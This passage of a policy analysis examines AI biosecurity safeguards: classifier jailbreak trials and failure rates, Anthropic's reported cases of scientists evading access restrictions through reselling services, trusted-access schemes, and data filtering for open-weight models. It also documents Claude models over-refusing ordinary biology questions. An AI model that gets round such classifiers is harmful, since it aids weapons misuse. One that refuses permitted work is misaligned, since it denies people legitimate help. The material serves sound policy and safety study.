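SecureBio's BioTIER tests which biology requests AI models refuse. Its 542 prompts, written by experts with doctorates, are divided into three tiers. The top tier is narrow and covers the most catastrophic risks. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict it, offer the second tier to verified researchers, and let everyone use the third. A legislature could require developers to block the top tier but give them more freedom with the second, where experts are more likely to disagree.

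### Attack success, false refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the classifiers in early 2025. The first was a prototype that refused many harmless requests. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

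The researchers designed the second version for everyday use and trained it to block information about chemical weapons. With this classifier, the share of automated jailbreaks that got past the system fell from 86% to less than 5%. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing. These are good results, but the long human trial tested the prototype, and the second version faced only automated attacks.

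Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs many reliable answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. A trained scientist who lacks only one piece of information might need fewer and less reliable answers, so a classifier that stops every universal jailbreak could still fail to stop that person.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system harder to fool and reduced the compute it needs. Their "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request, so it can recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own. They then added a first check that uses less compute and passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes.

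| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here means that a method got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final system's refusal rate is the share of requests it flagged, one in 2,000, while running in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 study, the final one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models,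 but it suggests that computing cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer to leave classifiers out.

The evidence that the final system is also safer is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious failure in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. If the new system were no better, we would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be

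$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 12\%$$

So the improvement is likely real but could be luck. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although one tester may make thousands of similar ones. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the main testing programme found some for the version with two classifiers, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

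Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that worked on the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. An attacker who used either would get much less reliable advice, but the large gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a method that lowers accuracy less.

The low rate of false refusals is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology and all the false refusals fall on them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean wrongly refusing 5% of biology requests, so a biologist who sends 20 a day would be refused about once a day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Developers should therefore publish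 a refusal rate for ordinary biology and chemistry requests as well as one for all requests.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when very few people are malicious. Take one million conversations, ten of them malicious, and a classifier that detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\quad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

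Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are malicious. A developer that banned every flagged user would mostly be banning honest customers.

Now add a second review that keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones:

$$9.5 \times 0.90 \approx 8.6 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\quad 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10 \text{ false alarms}$$

Almost half of the remaining alarms are now real. The developer misses about 1.4 of the ten malicious conversations, slightly more than with the first classifier alone, but gets 99% fewer false alarms.

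This assumes that the two reviews make independent errors, so the second is no more likely to misclassify a conversation if the first did. In practice, their errors are likely to overlap. Both may flag a virologist's legitimate question because it contains worrying words, and both may miss a well-disguised request. If the second review kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, there would be 200 false alarms, and only about 4% of the remaining alarms would be real. The second review should therefore use different information from the first, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's institution.

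The second review also determines how many human reviewers the developer needs. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, with the same share of malicious ones, and a person needs half an hour to examine each alarm. If people examined everything the first classifier flagged, about 10,000 alarms a day, the developer would need more than 600 reviewers working eight-hour days. If an automated second review came first, about 186 alarms would remain, enough work for 12 people. Reviewers would still need to know enough biology or chemistry to understand what they were reading, and such people are scarce.

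For privacy, the number of innocent people affected matters more than the percentage. In the original example, an automated system rechecks 1,000 innocent conversations per million, and a person reads ten. Some of these may contain unpublished research or a patient's medical details. Homeland Security News Wire argues that monitoring can be proportionate if the rules are clear and companies limit how long they keep records and who can access them. A carve-out could set these limits in law so that a duty to look for weapons misuse doesn't become a general licence to read private conversations.

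A short retention period protects privacy but makes a slow weapons project harder to detect. At launch, Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Some companies can't accept this because their work is confidential. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that stores business customers' data in cloud infrastructure they control, to be introduced in phases from autumn 2026. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. Anthropic says the system will give complete privacy without weakening protection against misuse. Outsiders should test this claim, because investigators have little to review if nobody has kept the conversation.

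### Five cases of worrying research

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the best public evidence of what monitoring finds. Its five biological cases involved working scientists who used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help a virus spread and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a system that relied on blocking alone would have taken no further action. Because of the military connection, Anthropic investigated further and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does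 not sell it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the research continued, with Claude giving editorial help on some of the results. The service sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have.

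The classifiers did little in the other three cases. In one, a customer of another reselling service had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Investigators traced the service's logins to infrastructure it shared with accounts they had already banned. The application was about the genes that a family of viruses uses to disable immune defences. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to disable those defences.

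The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a system for designing new molecules from venoms. The stated goal was painkillers, but the system could also have designed paralysing compounds. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The classifiers mostly allowed this work, as intended, because they were designed to keep known weapons from novices. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist doing identical work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules.

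Intent was hard to judge because the work was dual-use. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in comments to The New York Times quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. A sophisticated attacker would be unlikely to announce a plan to kill people. Even the scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Vague reports look suspicious, but a laboratory might also write them to protect unpublished work.

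Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so Engadget's headline overstates the evidence. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries partly because of this uncertainty about intent. Without the names, outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases. Anthropic also chose the five cases as examples. In 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

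Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law provides the same protection. She is right that relying on a company's choice is weak protection, but her summary that Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats" overstates the classifiers' role. In three of the cases, the protection came mainly from people who investigated accounts after Claude had helped.

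A law that required developers to block only help with known weapons would probably have missed the same three, and one that applied only when a developer could prove malicious intent might have missed all five. A carve-out could instead require a review when dangerous research coincides with signs of deception, such as a false location or a hidden institution. The reviewer could restrict the account without determining the scientist's intent, but an honest user should have a way to appeal.

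### Biologists' complaints and Anthropic's response

Fable 5's broad blocks quickly annoyed people with no interest in weapons. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects complaints from July. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, could not get an answer about the main open questions in cancer research and gave up on the model. Another user had trouble with a question about mitochondria. Fable 5 displayed a notice that its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work.

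In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a longer critique on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological danger while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. If every new model had to have Fable 5's original safeguards, people could lose access to help with their own health or with undergraduate coursework. The writer also fears that alarming claims will lead governments to regulate biotechnology too harshly. The examples support the objection to the blocks well. The trials in Anthropic's system cards weaken the charge of poor evidence, although outsiders can't check much of that evidence.

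Anthropic had expected many false refusals. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a very broad classifier so that people in other fields could use the model immediately, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic deliberately had the classifier block requests that were very likely harmless as a safety margin, since missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic.

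Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology much more easily, but the company admitted that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to serve people doing that work through trusted access.

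The 85% figure measures convenience better than safety. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't give the share of these requests that the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company found a more accurate classifier, accepted more risk, or did some of both. Publishing the old and new classifiers' miss rates on the same test would help settle this.

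False refusals also weaken security if scientists move to services with less monitoring. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher and a colleague asked several models in September about a laboratory technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert molecular biologist, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

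This was one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence about which model is best at biology. But it shows that a refusal can send an honest scientist elsewhere without keeping the information from anyone. The researcher also complained that Claude was erratic, refusing a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussing the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week. Such a classifier is hard for honest users to work with and gives a regulator little confidence that it blocks the intended requests.

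SecureBio's repeated tests can show whether such problems persist. BioTIER measures how many harmless prompts a model answers and how many hazardous ones it refuses, so a regulator could ask for both figures after every major change. A developer could get credit for answering more ordinary biology questions only if it also showed that it still blocked dangerous ones.

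## Giving vetted scientists access

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send a model the same request, and no classifier can tell from the words alone which of them sent it. Under trusted access, the developer checks scientists and their institutions before lifting any restrictions for them.

Vetting can make it reasonable for a developer to answer scientists' requests that it should block for the public. If answering a malicious user does a million times as much harm as refusing an honest one, the developer should block a request when the chance that the user is malicious is above about one in a million. If one in 100,000 members of the public who make a certain request is malicious, the developer should therefore block it. If vetting turns away 99% of malicious applicants and admits all the honest ones, the chance of malice falls to about one in 10 million, and the developer should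 answer. But if answering a malicious user does a billion times as much harm as refusing an honest one, the limit drops to about one in a billion, and the developer should refuse vetted scientists too.

Real vetting probably catches far fewer than 99%, because it detects false names much better than bad intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that even after investigating the scientists in its five biological cases, Anthropic could not "assert that they intended harm". Trained biologists may also gain more from AI than novices do, so a scheme that selects for qualifications admits the people best able to misuse what it offers. Developers therefore also need to limit what each person can access and monitor how they use it.

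### From application to revocation

A developer can verify an applicant's identity by accepting a university email address, which is easy to check but also easy for someone else to use, or by asking for a government identity document and a photograph. Anthropic introduced limited biometric checks in April 2026 through an outside firm, Persona, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Some users objected, partly because one of Persona's investors also has a stake in Anthropic. Scientists who need a restricted model can't easily refuse to provide these documents, so the developer should keep them only as long as it needs them.

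Even a thorough identity check shows only who opened the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports cases of misuse involving stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year, a programme with 5,000 users should expect five stolen accounts a year. Individual logins with physical security keys are harder to steal than a password shared by a whole laboratory, which also hides who made each request.

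Verifying the institution brings in other people who could notice misuse. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations that want to use its main models for biology to show that the research fits their mission. The conditions also include channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. These are sensible precautions against a rogue employee, but applicants declare them by ticking boxes on a form. They are also little use if the institution itself is hiding something.

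Developers can save time by keeping a list of recognised universities and companies, but the list will often omit small and foreign laboratories. Assessing each applicant separately is fairer but slower, and it requires staff who can judge a biosafety committee in an unfamiliar country.

The developer then records what the access is for. "Vaccine research" is too broad, because almost any experiment on a virus could fall under it. The record should list the type of organism, the tasks, the people and an end date, so that a reviewer can see when the use no longer matches it. Research often changes direction, so scientists need a quick way to amend the record. Otherwise, they will keep their project descriptions vague.

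The purpose should also determine which capabilities the developer unlocks. Someone designing a vaccine protein may need detailed answers about its structure but nothing about how the virus spreads. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved institutions more detail on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weaponisation. Dividing capabilities more finely gives better protection but causes more mistaken refusals, which most scientists joined the programme to avoid.

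Logs let a reviewer check whether a scientist's work matches its stated purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos usage data for 30 days by default. Anthropic says that business customers who move to its planned customer-controlled storage will also, by default, carry out any human review themselves. That suits a drug company with secrets to protect, but the reviewer might be a malicious insider or work for one. For biology, the most serious alerts should also go to someone outside the customer's organisation.

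Regular review is meant to catch approvals that have outlived their purpose, because people finish projects or change jobs and keep their logins. Suppose that this happens at a steady rate $\lambda$ and that the developer renews approvals every $T$ years. The average share of approvals that are out of date is then

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2 a year, nearly a fifth of users move on in the first year. On average, about 25% of approvals will then be out of date if they are renewed every three years, 9% if renewed annually and 2.5% if renewed quarterly. Institutions could achieve much the same with less effort by telling the developer as soon as someone leaves, provided they remember to.

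When something goes wrong, the developer can cut off access within minutes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to warn users or slow or limit their access, which is useful when the evidence is ambiguous. But cutting off access doesn't take back answers the model has already given, and a banned user can return under a new identity. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that one operator did this. Developers could share the details of people they ban, though one company's mistake might then shut an honest scientist out of every model. A short suspension with a quick appeal is a better first response than a ban unless the danger is obvious.

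### The schemes now running

OpenAI has several overlapping programmes. The largest is built around its specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). A related scheme is for pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, 2026). Anthropic has one programme for life scientists and a separate one for cybersecurity.

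| Programme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a legitimate biology purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research with a clear public benefit; US business customers from April 2026, eligible organisations worldwide from September | OpenAI's most capable biology models |
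| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers in dual-use areas |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of biosecurity tools, and government partners | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals; only US organisations at the September launch | Mythos models with safeguards suited to professional research |

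These programmes suit large organisations best. Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher were among the companies working with GPT-Rosalind at its launch. Institutions apply for special access through their OpenAI account representative, and a small laboratory may not have one. OpenAI covers the cost of Rosalind Biodefense, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, which removes one obstacle. But that programme is only for people building defences such as early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

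Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. The public gets Fable, and vetted users get Mythos. A vetted biologist gets looser biology safeguards while all the others stay in place, so approval for protein research doesn't bring help with hacking. OpenAI now does much the same with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. With this arrangement, the developer doesn't have to train a second model, and vetted scientists don't have to settle for an older one. But the safeguards depend heavily on the access system, because a mistake in one account's settings could unlock everything that the public version blocks.

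Anthropic was slow to offer scientists this alternative. In August, two months after Fable 5's launch, the company was still setting up the programme with the US government and had only just enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Biology and chemistry researchers had to use its weaker Opus models in the meantime. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Chemists are worse off because the programme is for life sciences. Someone who works on detecting chemical weapons could have as good a reason for access as a vaccine researcher and still not qualify.

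The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will receive trusted access but has no announced role in granting it to others. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* appears to reprint the government's own description. The government is giving £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits and other support. Because the companies are mostly giving their own products, the lab will need public or philanthropic money for salaries and laboratories. Both companies also promise access to restricted models, which OpenAI will provide through Rosalind Biodefense. Google DeepMind will only "look to provide" such access.

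The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. It will start with early detection of biological threats and the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times puts the wider biosecurity initiative at £165 million. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) gives its figures in euros. If those figures are read as pounds, £100 million is for the lab and the other £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens.

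The announcement gives no detailed conditions for the lab's access to models, so it is unclear which staff will qualify, how much of their work the companies can see, or what happens if a company withdraws. These terms matter because much of the lab's research could come to depend on two suppliers. A public body with its own budget is in a good position to negotiate them, and could publish the agreed terms for universities to copy.

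### Lessons from pathogen licensing

The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens. Under the Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run, a laboratory must register before it can hold any pathogen or toxin on a federal list. It must also name a responsible official and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal and other government records, and approval lasts for up to three years. People who are denied approval can appeal. For the most dangerous agents, the institution must also keep assessing whether its staff are suitable.

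AI companies can't search those government records or send federal inspectors into a laboratory. The programme protects physical material, which is much easier to lock up than a model's answer. It also relies on a list, so it is poorly suited to designs nobody has seen before. Its vetting can't exclude every dangerous insider either. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked legitimately with anthrax at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove this.

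The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has proposed managed access for biological design tools, which bases controls on the tool instead of the laboratory. Developers would leave low-risk tools open and ask more of users as the possible harm rose. NTI also wants legitimate researchers around the world to keep access, whereas the Select Agent Program is a national system. Managed access has one main weakness, which is that it depends on judging each tool's risk, and two developers could judge similar tools differently.

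A trusted-access law could take the sliding scale from NTI and the right of appeal from the Select Agent Program. It could also accept a current Select Agent registration as evidence that an institution is sound. It should not require registration, because many groups that design vaccines on computers hold no dangerous pathogens and have never needed to register.

### One request from three applicants

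Suppose a public model blocks detailed help with redesigning a viral protein for a vaccine. Three applicants ask the developer to unlock that help. All three are telling the truth, but the developer doesn't know that.

When a university vaccine group applies for access, the developer confirms the lead scientist's identity, checks with the university that the group exists, and asks for the biosafety committee's approval and the research plan. Each student gets a separate login. The group gets access to protein design and data analysis for one family of viruses, and this access ends after a year or when the grant does, whichever comes first. The developer should refuse if the plan goes beyond what the committee approved, or if the university won't take responsibility for the accounts. It should make these checks even if the group is prestigious, since an insider planning misuse would benefit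 from that prestige too.

**A start-up without institutional review.** The company has six employees and no biosafety committee. It would struggle to meet OpenAI's conditions on insider risk, such as separating the duties of people with special privileges, because one person probably has several of those duties. The developer can check the company's registration, owners, investors and premises, and ask it to pay for review by an independent committee or find a university partner. At first the company gets the same design capability for one protein, for three months, and an outside reviewer reads a sample of the logs. If nothing looks wrong, the developer extends the period and widens the scope. The developer could refuse the company for hiding its owners or not identifying its contractors, but not for being small.

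**An independent researcher** applies for access. She has a doctorate and several good publications but works from home. The developer can confirm her identity and record, but nobody nearby could notice if she changed her plans or someone else used her login. OpenAI's terms require an organisational affiliation, so she would probably fail at this stage however good her project was. The developer could instead let her work through a host university, on its computers and under its supervision, with the same limits as the vaccine group. If she can't find a host, the developer should refuse the unlocked capability and leave her with the public model. It should also tell her what would change the decision, and should not record the refusal as a sign of suspicion.

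None of the three would get help making a pathogen more dangerous, because their purpose doesn't require it. Treating them differently is defensible because the treatment depends on how well someone else can check their work. But the university group has to do much less than the others, and the scientists in Anthropic's five cases were also professionals. If a developer finds from its records that supervised outsiders cause no more trouble than universities do, it should relax the conditions for the outsiders.

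### Who should decide

Many scientists dislike the idea of a software company deciding who may do biology. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable 5's blocks drew an immediate backlash. Critics could also object to the terms of the access programmes. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and change the terms by posting new ones. The published terms include no right of appeal. Customers must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from use that breaks the terms, a risk that a drug company can bear more easily than a start-up.

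Developers that vet scientists can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*), so an applicant may have to describe unpublished work to a company that could become a competitor. There is no evidence that Anthropic has misused an application, but a public licensing office would not have the same incentive to do so. Developers also sell to the people they vet, and may find it hard to refuse an important customer.

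Defenders can reply that withholding one model doesn't stop anyone from doing biology, since scientists can still use weaker models and every tool they had before. Scientists have probably lost little so far. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that no fully AI-discovered drug had got through the final phase of clinical trials. This reply will weaken as models improve. If a laboratory can't compete without a restricted model, refusing it access comes close to excluding it from the field.

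A better defence is that there is currently no public licence for companies to rely on. If they could not choose their users, they would have to give dual-use help to everyone or to no one. They also know their own systems and can react to misuse much faster than a government office. So it is reasonable to let them decide for now, but not without rules.

Government involvement brings its own risk. The US government is already a partner in Anthropic's programme, and it has previously restricted access to the company's models without publishing its full reasons. An official who dislikes a university or a foreign country could do as much damage as a biased company, and scientists would find it harder to avoid that official by switching suppliers.

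Under a public licence, an independent office could verify people and institutions and hear appeals, while each developer would choose the scope of access, keep the logs and suspend accounts in an emergency. One credential that several developers accepted would save small laboratories from repeating paperwork. It would also be more valuable to a thief, so each developer would still need its own login security. Because the licence would apply to users rather than models, it would not require the approval system for new models that the administration has rejected.

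Such an office would take time to set up, and until it exists, a carve-out could require companies to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed period, give written reasons and pay for an appeal to someone outside the company. It should also bar them from using the contents of applications in their own research. Outside reviewers could check whether companies follow these rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. Their announced task is to assess the company's models and safety practices, but they could also examine a sample of approvals and refusals to find out whether small and foreign laboratories do worse than large American ones with equally good supervision.

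## Covering open-weight models, design tools and materials

Trusted access works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, identity checks and logs, and cheaply remove its refusals, just as a thief could with stolen weights. Anthropic could rewrite Fable 5's biology classifier after launch, but a developer can't correct a mistake in a model people have already downloaded, because they can keep the old version indefinitely.

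Any duty on the developer therefore has to take effect before publication. The federal testing framework left out open-weight models in August 2026, and developers usually publish the weights of biological design tools too. For all these models, protection depends mostly on what the developer kept out of the model and how hard it is to get materials.

### How long hosted controls hold alone

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

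Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model with excellent safeguards, and an open model without working safeguards matches it four months later. Over ten years, the hosted model's safeguards would have kept the ability from the public for 4 of 120 months, or about 3% of the time. A carve-out that covered only hosted models would mostly delay the danger. The delay would still be useful if someone told DNA suppliers and health agencies what was coming, because they could use the time to prepare.

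The four-month figure is rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

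None of these figures measures the lag in biology, which could be longer if the best closed models learn from laboratory data that other developers can't get, or shorter if one open developer concentrates on science. They also leave out safeguards. An attacker can't use an ability that a hosted model's classifiers reliably block, so an open model may already be the most useful one available to them, even if it is months behind. CAISSI could estimate the lag in biology directly by giving every major open model the same biology tests as the closed ones and recording how many months apart they reach each score.

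### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so a little further training can undo it. If the model never learned the dangerous material, someone who wants to add that knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

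O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full data and the others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list and kept the document if it had fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this way. A small language model then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is a weak reason to leave it out. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

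The researchers tested the models with questions on harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on unrelated text, which many honest users do, didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly weakened safeguards added after training.

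Compared with the original training, this is still a small amount of retraining:

$$\frac{305 \text{ million tokens}}{550 \text{ billion tokens}} \approx 0.06\%$$

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run the first hundred training steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might need rarer expertise. This would hinder a novice much more than a state, which may already have the data and the experts.

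Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A safeguard added after training helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood every combination of attacks. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. But a model can explain a passage that a novice would not understand.

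The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because a developer could train the model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only when a vetted scientist logs in. A mistake in one account's settings would then expose the library only to that account's user, and someone who stole the weights would not get the library.

The study used small models. By Epoch's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 250 times as many as the study used for each model. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers don't yet fully understand which training data produce which abilities, and that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This suggests that removing all virology from the training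 data would work better than removing only its few most dangerous parts, but it would also remove material that vaccine researchers need.

Newer work tries to reduce this cost or make the protection last longer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless document may contain a few unwanted lines. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further than filtering and actively push the model away from unwanted text while it trains. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the size of each training step, and $L$ for the model's error in predicting a text. Their method alternates between two kinds of step:

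$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{keep}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{remove}}$$

The first is ordinary training, which makes the model better at the text the developer wants to keep. The second is the same training with the sign reversed, which makes the model worse at the text the developer wants to remove. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless test case. To make a one-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered model, an attacker would need more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as if the developer had only filtered the data. The suppression also makes the model somewhat less accurate on other text, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger. Nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well on a model a thousand times bigger.

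Most frontier developers already do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they examined had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. A carve-out could require anyone who publishes a capable model to explain this, at least confidentially. It should not accept filtering alone, because the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others.

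The developer should also have to test a copy that experts have tried to retrain, since that is closer to what an attacker would use than the published version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to do this realistically as a problem that is still unsolved. A regulator could start by setting a fixed budget of computing and expert time for the retraining, and raise it as retraining gets cheaper.

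### Leaving data out of biological design tools

Data exclusion is even more important for biological design tools, which can't refuse a request. Evo 2, published in February 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, is one of the largest. It analyzes and generates DNA sequences, has up to 40 billion parameters, and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so Evo 2 performed poorly on them.

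By the usual formula, the training took about

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. This is 22 times the threshold for biological models in the Biden order, which Trump had revoked a month before the release, but only about a forty-fifth of the threshold in current US laws and bills. No US rule required the developers to leave anything out. They did it voluntarily, and another developer could decide differently.

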